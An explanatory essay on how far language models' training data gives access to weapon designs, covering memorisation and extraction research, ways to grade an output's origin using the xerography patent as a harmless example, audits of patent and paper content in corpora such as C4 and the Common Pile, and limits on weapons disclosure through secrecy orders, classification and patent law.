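# Dangerous weapon designs in language models' training data, and how to tell memorised content from new invention

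## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these programs on trillions of words, including patents, scientific papers, technical manuals, novels, forum posts and news. A small part of this text concerns weapons, or the chemistry, biology and engineering that weapons share with ordinary industry. The weapons that cause most concern are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), and the abbreviation also covers the knowledge behind them.

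Whether training data gives a model access to weapon designs depends on what "access" means, because the word has several senses and one can apply without the others. A document can be in the training text without leaving a recoverable trace in the model. A model can also recite a design word for word to someone who could have found the same page in a minute. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what training does to a document.

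### How training turns text into numbers

Developers first gather the corpus, the text on which they will train the model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and the unit in which the field measures text. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values. The first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. The training software takes a stretch of the corpus and has the model compute a probability for every token that could come next. It compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step across the whole corpus. The result is a fixed set of weights, which is all the model retains from the text.

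*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a trained model that, after "The dog barked at the", may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon". To generate text, a separate rule uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the prompt. The model then computes probabilities for the next token. Some rules always pick the most likely token, while others draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

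The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Products of this kind shrink very fast as the token probabilities fall. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.99, random drawing yields the passage word for word about 60% of the time, but at 0.5 per token the chance is roughly one in a quadrillion. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a particular training text because it was trained on it, which here means that training has raised the text's probability far above what its predictability alone would explain.

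A model is therefore not an archive that anyone can search. A technician can locate the bits that store an ordinary file, but Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who built a model typically cannot tell which pieces of information it retains or where they are. Some models are also too small to hold a full copy of their training data. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, described his company's image generator as a hundred terabytes of pictures compressed into a file of two to four gigabytes, a reduction of at least 25,000 times.

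Some passages do survive in a model. Lemley, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy was a 99.2% match by simple measures of similarity, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. They then tried much the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and got nothing close to the book's text. The model did produce the hero's names, James Stark and Sandman Slim, though neither was in the prompt.

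Those names may have come from the novel or from reviews of it elsewhere in the corpus. Either way, facts can remain in a model even when the exact sentences do not. This matters more for a technical document than for a novel, because a person who wants to build something needs the facts but not the exact wording.

How much memorisation researchers find depends on the model, the text and the method used to detect it. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and warn that each figure applies only to its own experimental set-up. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data. They can also memorise text while still learning the language, not only later when they begin to overlearn their examples. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows Pythia, a family of openly released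 models, through training. Much of the memorisation developed before scores on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at around step 10,000.

Courts have disagreed about whether such a model "contains" a work. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal. A London court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to ask how easily someone can extract the work. That test suits weapon designs too, because a passage stored in the weights gives nobody access until someone finds a prompt that brings it out.

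### Text in the weights and text in the prompt

A model in daily use also works on text that reaches it while it runs: whatever the user types or pastes, and whatever a search tool fetches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls knowledge in the weights "parametric" and knowledge in outside documents "non-parametric", and writes the probability of an answer in a system with search as a sum over the documents that the search might return:

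P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, document) × P(document | question)

The second factor comes from the search tool, but the first still comes from the weights, so even an answer based on a fetched page depends partly on training. The weights have a knowledge cutoff, a date after which no text is supposed to be in the training corpus, while a live search tool can also fetch text published after that date.

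It can be hard to tell whether a model's answer came from its training or from a document supplied to it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that when the two conflict, the answer often follows the training. A link under an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the linked document.

The opposite mistake is to attribute text to training when the model copied it from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by asking ChatGPT to repeat passages. It exactly repeated both a line from *Star Trek* that was probably in its training data and a piece of newly written prose. They also tested another model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, on 3,000 passages of each kind, and it succeeded equally often with both, so copying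 from the prompt doesn't show whether a passage was in the training data.

Anyone tracing the source of a worrying output first needs to know what was in the prompt and which tools were switched on. Tools also matter for remedies, because leaving a document out of the training corpus does not stop a search tool from fetching it. A commercial product's filters may block an output that the underlying model would have produced, so a chatbot's refusal is weak evidence about what the model's weights contain.

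### Four questions in place of one

With that in hand, the question about access splits into four.

1. Is the document in the corpus?
2. Does the model retain it?
3. Did this particular output come from it?
4. Does the model give a person more than reading would?

As *Sandman Slim* shows, a text's presence in the corpus does not establish that the model retained it. Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text as a test that it is stored. If extraction succeeds, the text was in the corpus and the model retained it. A failed attempt leaves both questions open, as Cooper and colleagues note, because another method might have worked.

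Whether a given output came from a given document is a matter of provenance, the field's word for the training documents from which an output, or the ability to produce it, came. A match in wording is less conclusive than it looks. Cooper and colleagues used a method that searches for a short prompt able to draw out a chosen sentence, and it drew a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of the model Llama 2 13B. It also drew out a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model's knowledge cutoff. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but success with this method cannot establish it. (Testers have ways to correct for this, chiefly by running the same test on text that the model cannot have seen.)

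The last of the four questions is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Most of the harm people fear depends on uplift, though most public argument about training data concerns the corpus. Uplift can be zero even when the other three answers are all yes, if the document is a free web page that the model merely recites. It can also be large when the document was never in the corpus, if the model works out the same content from general science and explains it to someone who could not have followed the original.

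### Four grades of origin

An output can be close to the documents behind it or far from them, and a harmless invention can illustrate the range. In the 1930s Chester Carlson worked at an electronics firm where people copied patent documents by hand. According to the United States patent office (USPTO, 2001), his wish to end that work led him to the first dry-copying method for making images, now better known as xerography. He first applied for a patent on 18 October 1937, and the patent, *Electrophotography* (Carlson, 1942), was issued on 6 October 1942.

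Carlson coated a metal plate with a thin layer of a material such as sulphur, which insulates in the dark and conducts slightly in the light. He charged the layer by rubbing it with a handkerchief in the dark, then projected the image of a page onto it. The charge drained into the metal where light fell and stayed where the letters were black. Powder sprinkled on the plate stuck to the charged areas, and a puff of air removed the rest. A sheet of paper pressed against the plate picked up the powder, and heat fixed it in place.

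A verbatim copy reproduces a source's wording. Suppose a model describes electrophotography as using "materials which are insulators in the dark but which become partial conductors when illuminated". The patent *Electrophotography* contains those words. Google Patents' scanned text of it also contains errors such as "photcconductive", and "olf" for "off". An output with the same errors would be very hard to explain except as a copy of a scan.

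A paraphrase expresses the same idea in different words. *Xerography*, a history by Myers, a scientist who joined Xerox in 1964, describes the process in six numbered steps and modern vocabulary. A search for matching phrases would probably miss the link to Carlson's patent. It isn't a pure paraphrase, because in Myers's version an electric charge behind the paper pulls the powder across, whereas Carlson pressed the paper on and preferred to wet or wax it first. Paraphrases of old designs tend to include later improvements. They also have more than one possible source. Carlson, for example, described the method again in a later patent for a copying machine, *Electrophotographic apparatus* (Google Patents).

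In a recombination, every part is public but no single source puts the parts together. For example, Carlson warned that too long an exposure drains the copier's whole plate and ruins the contrast. Suppose a corpus contains his patent and an unrelated manual that describes a timer switch for a lamp. A model that suggests putting the timer on the copier's lamp has combined two published ideas in a sensible way that takes little imagination.

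An invention has a working idea that is in no earlier source and does not follow in an obvious way from earlier sources. Carlson's 1937 proposal for xerography is an example. The American Physical Society describes it as a combination of two known facts, that opposite charges attract and that some materials conduct better after exposure to light. It was therefore also a recombination, but it counts as an invention because the step from those two facts to a copying machine was not obvious. An output that fits the descriptions of both recombination and invention is graded as an invention, the higher of the two.

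The grade also depends on the date, because it is a judgement against prior art, which is everything made public before a given day. A description of dry copying that counted as an invention in 1937 would be a paraphrase now. A model trained only on text from before 1937 might still work out the process unaided. Its output would be new relative to its training data even though the process is already public, so anyone who calls an output "novel" ought to specify whether they mean relative to the training data or to all prior art.

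Some experimental evidence supports a middle ground between copying and novelty. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) sorted the outputs of image generators by their distance from the nearest training picture and from one another. The outputs were mostly copies when the models had little training data and mostly new when they had a lot. As the amount of data increased, a third kind of output became more common around the transition and then less common again. These pictures matched nothing in the training set, but the model generated them repeatedly. The models were mainly small image generators, so the finding applies only loosely to text. Distance between pictures also doesn't indicate whether an idea works.

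### Origin and danger

The four grades describe where an output came from, not how much harm it could do, so a copied output is not necessarily safer than an invented one.

A verbatim copy of Carlson's patent is not original, but the design in it is sound. Myers calls its six-step process the core of every xerographic copier and printer made in the 77 years after it. A memorised weapon design would also be unoriginal, but it would be correct if its source was.

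Turning a sound design into a working machine can still take years. Myers counts 21 years of work between the invention of xerography and the Xerox 914, the copier that made it a commercial success in 1959. In that time, engineers replaced the plate material, the charging method and the powder system, and automated the steps. The first commercial model, released in 1949, took a skilled operator four minutes per copy, while the 914 made seven copies a minute at the press of a button. How much a design helps someone depends on what they can already do.

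New designs often fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists as a basic limitation that models produce confident, plausible and false statements when a query goes beyond their reliable knowledge, and an unfamiliar design may be an error of that kind. Suppose a model is the first to propose coating a copier plate with metallic selenium. The plate would not work because, as Carlson explained, metallic selenium cannot hold a charge on its surface even in the dark, so no powder sticks. The proposal would not count as an invention, since the definition requires a working idea. Yet the Battelle Memorial Institute, the research organisation that took up Carlson's process in 1944, made one of its key advances with amorphous selenium. The two proposals differ only in the form of selenium, and a reader who didn't know the physics could not tell which one works.

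## Finding out how much patent and technical text a training corpus holds

Auditing a training corpus mostly means counting. An auditor who has the files can count the amount of text from each website, the number of documents of a given kind and the number of tokens in them, and can then search for particular texts. These counts can give very different impressions of the same corpus. They also describe what the developer collected, which may differ from what the model was trained on.

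### C4, a web crawl from 2019

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, began as the April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Researchers at Google filtered the snapshot to keep natural English, which left 365 million documents (each the text from one web address) and 156 billion tokens. C4 is now dated, since current models are trained on far more text, but outsiders could download it and count what was in it.

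In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues ranked the websites in C4 by number of tokens. To their surprise, patents.google.com came first, and a second patent site, patents.com, made the top ten. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, several newspapers, the journal publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer, and Scribd, a site where people upload documents.

C4 contains very few of the world's patents. Dodge and colleagues also counted the patents from Google's site by the office that issued them, and their counts add up to 90,671, of which 70,489 came from the US patent office. The total is 0.025% of C4's documents, or about one in 4,000.

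A site can supply one document in 4,000 and still rank first because patents are long and the rest of the web is scattered over a huge number of sites. The average C4 document has 427 tokens. In a later corpus that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Common Pile v0.1*, the average patent document has about 9,700. If the patents in C4 were about as long, their share of the corpus works out as follows:

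90,671 patents × 9,700 tokens ≈ 880 million tokens

880 million ÷ 156 billion ≈ 0.6%

This figure is rough because the two groups split text into tokens differently and C4's filters deleted some lines. Even so, the patents' share of tokens is more than twenty times their share of documents.

Neither percentage measures how much of the patent record C4 held, which is what matters for access. The US patent office issued patent number ten million in June 2018, so C4 held Google pages for at most about 0.7% of the US patents issued by the time of the crawl. The true share may be lower, because Google's site also carries applications that never became patents.

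Machine translation and scanning also introduced errors into some of this text. Patent offices usually require a particular language, and Google machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Dodge and colleagues treat that share as an upper bound on machine translation, because some of those offices also accept translations from the applicant. Many older patents were scanned from paper, and the software that turns scans into text misreads letters and skips words. Some old foreign patents were scanned and then translated, so the translation software worked from text that already had errors.

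The audit also found military websites in C4. Addresses ending in .mil, which are reserved for the US military, supplied 58,394 pages and about 33.9 million tokens. The British armed forces and Ministry of Defence supplied another 2,873 pages and 1.2 million tokens. Together these make up roughly 0.02% of C4. Military sites may publish base news and job advertisements as well as technical manuals, and Dodge and colleagues don't break the pages down by subject, so the figure gives little indication of how much of this text concerns weapons.

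### Searching for a particular document

You can't tell from counts by source whether a corpus contains a particular document, so the last step of an audit is to search for it. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the questions and answers in standard tests of language models, using a method that also works for patents. They looked for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and found anywhere from under 2% to over 50% of a test's items, depending on the test.

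The quickest way to check whether C4 contains Carlson's xerography patent is to search for the patent's web address. If that fails, an auditor can search for several distinctive sentences, preferably from different parts of the patent, since some corpora keep only one part. Scanning errors could hide a match, so it helps to search for likely misspellings too. Finding nothing is decent evidence that the text is absent, but much weaker evidence that the idea is absent, because Carlson's later patent covers the same method.

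Copies on other sites also affect counts, so a count for one domain is a minimum. The figure of 90,671 patents covers only patents.google.com and excludes any from patents.com. Scribd could hold patents, manuals or textbooks that users uploaded. A gateway to IPFS, a distributed file system, could too, and it was also among the 25 largest sources.

### What the filters removed

Counting patents in the raw crawl would have led to the opposite error. The English part of the April 2019 snapshot had 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens before C4's filters removed two thirds of the documents and almost nine tenths of the tokens.

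One of these filters dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. It removed about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of the ones that stayed, probably because a long text has more chances to contain a listed word. That would make long patents and papers more likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, health and law, so the filter unintentionally removed some technical text.

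Another filter deleted any line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark. This is a sensible way to remove menus and buttons, but it would also delete most headings, most table rows and many equations that stand on their own line. A patent can therefore count as present in C4 even though its measurements are missing.

### Corpora that take in patents in bulk

Other developers have collected patents directly instead of relying on web crawls. An early example is *The Pile* (2021), a corpus that *CCpdf* (Turski, 2023) describes as 885 gigabytes in 22 datasets. One of these, USPTO Backgrounds, is named after the background sections of US patents, which describe the problem and what earlier inventors tried. The design itself is mostly in other sections, the detailed description and the claims. The Pile could therefore include text from many patents but lack most of the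 design information in them, apart from any full patents collected through its web-crawl component.

(Gigabytes are a poor basis for comparing corpora, incidentally. Turski gives C4's size as 750 gigabytes and Dodge and colleagues give 305, because the second figure is for compressed files. Token counts are safer, even though groups define tokens differently.)

Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile in late 2024 from 30 sources, using only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. It includes 20.3 million US patent documents, which qualify because the government releases them into the public domain. These are both granted patents and published applications, with their background, description and claims. C4's 70,489 US patents are equal to about 0.35% of that number.

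The team then trained two models, called Comma, on a filtered and reweighted version of the data. The next table shows how filtering and reweighting affected the patents and, for comparison, the scientific papers from the peS2o collection. The figures are for the smaller training run, which used one trillion tokens.

| Stage | US patents and applications | peS2o papers |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 20.3 million documents, 1,003 GB | 6.3 million documents, 188 GB |
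| Left after filtering | 17.0 million documents, 661 GB | 6.1 million documents, 183 GB |
| Times read in main training | 0.25 | 6 |
| Tokens read in main training | 41.3 billion (4.1%) | 273.9 billion (27.4%) |
| Tokens in the final stage | none | 4.6 billion (12.2%) |

After filtering, patents made up 36% of the text in Kandpal and colleagues' corpus, more than any other source, but only 4.1% of the text used in training. The researchers had trained a small model on each large source separately, scored it on general tests, and given more weight to the sources that did well. They note that patents differ from ordinary language in wording, terminology and repetition. They left patents out of the final stage of training, which they reserved for text they judged to be of high quality.

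A reading rate of 0.25 means that Comma trained on only about a quarter of the patent text, roughly 4.3 million documents' worth, so finding a patent in the published corpus doesn't show that the model trained on it. Comma trained on each paper about six times, giving a typical paper 24 times the exposure of a typical patent and making it a far better candidate for memorisation.

Two models can also be trained on very different amounts of patent text from the same corpus. In one experimental run, Kandpal and colleagues devoted the first third of training to their largest sources, and two thirds of that text was patents. Over the whole run, the model was trained on about 250 billion patent tokens, which was about 24% of the total and nearly six times as many as for a comparable model trained on the standard mixture. The two models' average scores on eleven general tests were almost identical,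 at 53.5 and 53.8, so an outsider can't use ordinary benchmark scores to work out how many patents a model was trained on. None of the tests is about patents, so the scores don't show whether the model learned anything about inventions from the extra patent text.

Bulk collections are also more up to date than a crawl that includes some patents. *SciTBERT* (2026), which presents a family of models for scientific and technical language, used the claims, summaries, detailed descriptions and figure descriptions of every US patent application in a snapshot from 10 April 2026. The models appeared about six months later, in October.

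### Papers and PDF collections

Scientific papers now have a larger share of several open corpora than patents, which get the attention because they topped the C4 ranking. peS2o consists of open-access papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The version in the Common Pile keeps only openly licensed papers, published from 1970 to October 2024. Medicine is the largest field, with 2.4 million papers, and biology is second, with 1.5 million. Engineering has about 656,000, physics 413,000 and chemistry 406,000, and one paper can belong to several fields. The Common Pile also has 4.1 million biomedical articles from PubMed Central, the archive of the US National Institutes of Health.

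Subject labels such as "chemistry" are far too broad to measure hazard. Nearly all chemistry papers are harmless, and a paper relevant to weapons might be labelled medicine or environmental science. The labels do show how much legitimate expert knowledge a model can get from free and legal sources.

PDF files are a more recent addition. Many manuals, theses and government reports exist on the web mainly as PDFs, so a corpus built from ordinary web pages would miss them. FinePDFs is a large open collection of text from PDFs, and its subset FinePDFs-Edu contains educational and technical documents. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, used the subset in training a small English model that classifies and indexes text. Their corpus has about a trillion tokens from fourteen sources, including 54 billion from FinePDFs-Edu and 39 billion from peS2o. With arXiv preprints and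 PubMed Central added, papers and PDFs make up about 13% of the corpus.

The share of technical text depends heavily on the stage of training. Shtopko and colleagues trained first on short texts and last on long ones, which are mostly papers, books, legal texts and PDFs. From the first stage to the last, FinePDFs-Edu rose from 4.1% to 20% of the tokens, and peS2o rose from 2.8% to 16.7%. Quoting only the final stage's figures would greatly overstate how much technical text the model was trained on, because that stage had 3% of the total tokens.

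The model may have read patents even though none of its fourteen sources is a patent collection. Nearly three quarters of the tokens came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, the same crawl that brought patents.google.com into C4. Patents could also have come in as PDFs. A developer's list of datasets doesn't show what each one contains, so someone still has to examine the datasets themselves. The list may not reveal repeated pages either. *SciTBERT* points out that FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years may appear many times.

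*EngGPT2* (2026) names the public datasets in its training corpus, including FinePDFs, so outsiders can download and search them. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SKT, describes a corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens and names several of its web and code datasets. It describes the rest only by category, such as science, books and synthetic data, so nobody outside the company can search that part.

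### What gets lost between the page and the text

A document can pass every filter and still reach the model with parts missing. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, and software has to work out which of them form a sentence, a caption or a column of a table. When the software gets this wrong, a table turns into a run of numbers with no headings.

Equations are preserved better when developers start from a structured source. Shtopko and colleagues kept arXiv papers in LaTeX, the typesetting code that physicists and mathematicians write in, which preserved the notation. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues converted the equations in patents to LaTeX as well. Shtopko and colleagues also kept the section structure and figure captions of PubMed Central articles but dropped the reference lists.

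Drawings are the largest loss in a text-only corpus. A patent's description typically refers to numbered parts in its drawings, and the numbers stay in the text after the drawings are removed. *SciTBERT*'s corpus contains descriptions of figures but not the figures themselves. Chemical information is lost in a similar way, because chemists often show a compound as a drawn structure. If the author also wrote out the compound's name, it remains in the text, but otherwise the text may refer to a numbered formula that is no longer there.

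Missing figures matter more for some inventions than for others. A reader can follow Carlson's written explanation of xerography without his figures, but a patent on an intricate gear mechanism might be close to useless without its drawings. An auditor who reports only the number of documents will overstate what the model could have learned from patents that depend on their figures.

Old documents also risk being removed as bad scans. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out patents with an unusually large share of odd words, which can indicate a bad scan. This and their other filters cut the number of patents by 16% and the collection's volume by a third. The scan filter probably removed the oldest patents most often, since those began as paper.

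Developers can reverse all of these losses. For A.X K2, SKT's developers recovered text from PDFs using a model that processes page images and software that detects page layout. Developers can also train on the page images themselves, which preserves the drawings. An audit of a 2019 corpus is therefore a poor guide to what is missing from a 2026 model's training data.

### Corpora that outsiders cannot open

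All of this requires the files, which the companies behind the most capable models don't release. They used to publish somewhat more about the mixture. Dodge and colleagues list the make-up of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020: 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% a second web collection, 8% each from two sets of books, and 3% Wikipedia. But OpenAI kept the data private, and readers couldn't tell what subjects the books covered from the collections' names, Books1 and Books2.

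Today the usual source of information about a training corpus is the system card, a document about testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model. System cards tend to describe the corpus in a few sentences, as some combination of public web text up to a certain date, licensed data, data from users and contractors, and synthetic text. They give the approximate knowledge cutoff but very little about patents. Developers disclose so little partly because of legal risk. Kandpal and colleagues note that publishing unlicensed training data has led to takedown demands, including for the Pile.

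Lawsuits have made more information public. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors brought over the use of their books, Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling recorded that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The settlement later produced a searchable list of nearly half a million works, so anyone can look up a particular textbook. A listing shows that Anthropic had the book, but not that it trained on it, because the company selected parts of its library for training. Court records also cover only works whose owners can sue, and no one is likely to sue over a public-domain US patent.

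Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of its training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the names of large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume, with a shorter list for small firms. This is more useful than a system card because patents.google.com ought to appear on the list if it is as prominent in a model's training data as it was in C4.

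The domain list would still be only as informative as the weakest count in the C4 audit, because it would rank domains without supplying the documents. The template lets developers report the total amount of text as a broad range, such as one billion to ten trillion tokens, so nobody could calculate the patents' share. If a developer downloaded patents in bulk, the domain list would not show them, though the developer might list them as a dataset or include them in a general description.

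Researchers sometimes build a searchable stand-in for a training corpus. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) assembled an index of about 600 billion tokens from 14 public sources, including peS2o, arXiv and PubMed Central, as a proxy for pretraining data. Researchers can also search such an index for existing text that matches a model's output. A match shows that the document was available in the sort of dataset developers use, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the text was absent from training, because a closed corpus may be many times larger than the index.

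Patents would make up only a small share of a large training corpus. One pass through all the filtered patents in the Common Pile comes to about 165 billion tokens, or 2% of a corpus the size of A.X K2's. Kandpal and colleagues mention that Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and one pass through the patents would have been less than half a percent of that. The text is free, legally safe and available for bulk download, so lack of access is a poor reason to think that a large developer left it out.

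It is reasonable to assume by default that the developer of a large closed model could have used the entire US patent record and probably used some of it. Whether the training data included any particular patent is much less certain. Kandpal and colleagues also had the whole record, but they trained their own model on about a quarter of it. A commercial developer may have made a similar cut for quality, or may have deliberately removed hazardous documents.

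## What public patents and papers reveal about weapons, and what they leave out

A training set containing every published US patent would still lack some inventions, because the government blocks their publication. The rules are strictest for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act forbids patents on inventions "useful solely" in an atomic weapon. The section containing this ban, *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* in the U.S. Code (2010), also revoked any such patents already granted and promised their owners compensation.

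The word "solely" means that an invention useful in both a bomb and a power station can still get a patent. But according to BlueIron IP's *§2104.01 Barred by Atomic Energy Act*, which reproduces part of the patent examiners' manual, the patent office tells the Department of Energy about applications that appear to involve atomic energy and gives it access to them.

### Secrecy orders

Other inventions with military uses come under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, the patent office checks every new application for subject matter that might affect national security, and defence agencies then review those it flags. If an agency decides that publication would be harmful, the patent office imposes a secrecy order. The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the order ends (Federation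 of American Scientists, 2016).

The Federal Register (2025) lists three types of secrecy order. One blocks any disclosure that would amount to an illegal export. Another makes the applicant handle the technical data like any other classified material. A general order covers the remaining cases, including requests from agencies outside the Defense Department. Each order lasts a year, but agencies renew most of them year after year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

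The latest official figures, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, are for fiscal year 2024. At the end of that year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect. The government had imposed 356 new orders, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. The table doesn't include a reason for the increase. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored nearly four fifths of the new orders. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives a plausible but unofficial total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

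Secrecy orders affect very few patent applications. USPTO (2026) reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, so the 356 orders of 2024 amount to about one application in 1,300. The rate for weapons could be very different, because agencies choose which applications to suppress. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that most of the affected inventions seem to have military uses, and the government has not released its criteria. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell how much weapons technology is missing from the patent record.

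### Classification and journals

Much weapons work never reaches the patent office, because governments classify it. In the United States, officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act also treats information about the design of atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has seen it. Lawyers have long disputed whether this rule could bind a private citizen who works out such information from public sources.

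University research faces much looser checks. Since 1985, US policy has left fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. In 2003, a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they would sometimes ask for changes to a paper, or refuse to publish it, if its potential harm outweighed its benefit. But by the time an editor sees a manuscript, the researchers have finished the experiments and may have told colleagues about them.

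### What gets through

Some secret material becomes public after a delay. In *Atomic Patents*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, collected patent rights from its scientists. One application from the plutonium work, filed in December 1945, became a public patent in June 1965. The bar on atomic-weapon patents didn't block it, presumably because the chemistry also had civilian uses.

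Patents on conventional weapons can be published without such a delay. Inventors openly patent guns and ammunition, and the International Patent Classification has whole classes for them. An auditor who counts "weapon patents" in a corpus will probably count mostly these, which have little to do with CBRN weapons.

Chemical and biological weapons are harder to separate from ordinary science. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered the first nerve agent in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Pesticide and drug patents still contain weapons-related chemistry, and a government could not suppress all of it without holding back a good deal of agriculture and medicine. Biology has the same problem, since research on how a disease spreads helps vaccine makers and might also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

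The best-known dispute over research of this kind began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

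Those who wanted the papers cut argued that a published method would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. Supporters of full publication replied that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also pointed out that a shortened paper would be useful only if someone could send the full version to the right people, and no system for doing that existed. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board then examined revised manuscripts and changed its mind in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

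The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June. The journals published in full even in the most closely examined case of its kind, so a developer who wants such papers out of a corpus has to remove them itself.

### What a patent has to teach

In exchange for exclusive rights, an inventor must publicly describe how to make and use the invention. A patent fails this requirement, called enablement, if using the invention would take "undue experimentation" (Masur and Ouellette, 2025, *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*).

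The disclosure standard for patents assumes a reader who is already skilled in the field, so an inventor can leave out whatever such a person would know. A beginner may lack that knowledge. The invention also does not have to work well. For example, the early copiers based on Carlson's patent were slow.

Patents also tend to claim more than the inventor has made. In *Science Fiction* (2019), Freilich and Ouellette give the example of a researcher who has made one protein and expects slightly altered versions to work similarly. Her lawyer can describe those versions and predict how they will behave, and the patent may then cover them too. A long list of substances in a patent does not prove that anyone has made them all.

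Inventors can also hold back know-how. US law requires them to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 competitors have not been able to use a failure to do so as grounds for invalidating a patent.

Ouellette and Reinecke (2026), in *Examining Patent Disclosures*, found from interviews, public records and legal decisions that patent examiners and courts concentrate on whether an invention is new and largely overlook whether its description is usable or scientifically credible. Examiners have little time, limited training and weak incentives to check descriptions more closely. Scientific peer reviewers routinely find flawed methods and bad data analysis, and Ouellette and Reinecke think it would be surprising if patent applications were free of the same defects.

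Courts presume that a printed publication describes something a skilled reader could make. This presumption assigns the burden of proof in a lawsuit and is not evidence that the thing works. According to American Legal Blogger's *The Power of Prophetic Disclosures* (2026), the company Agilent has asked the Supreme Court to revisit the presumption, arguing that it gives untested speculation too much weight.

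### Experiments that nobody carried out

Some patents describe experiments that never took place. Patent lawyers call these "prophetic examples", and they are legal in the United States as long as the drafter avoids the past tense. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) quotes one in which a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer takes a plant extract for three years and his tumour shrinks. Real experiments had found the compound extremely toxic.

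Freilich used the tense rule to measure how common prophetic examples are. She collected 2.2 million US chemistry and biology patents and applications published between 1976 and 2017. She then wrote software that found their examples sections and sorted the 12.3 million examples by verb tense. In granted patents, 17% of the examples were prophetic. Of the patents that had an examples section, 24% mixed real and prophetic examples and another 6% had only prophetic ones.

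These figures are probably slightly low. A patent agent checked 100 examples by hand and found that the software had misclassified nine, including six prophetic examples it had classified as real. The method also depends on drafters following the rule. They have good reason to, because a court can declare a whole patent unenforceable if its owner presented a prediction as a completed experiment.

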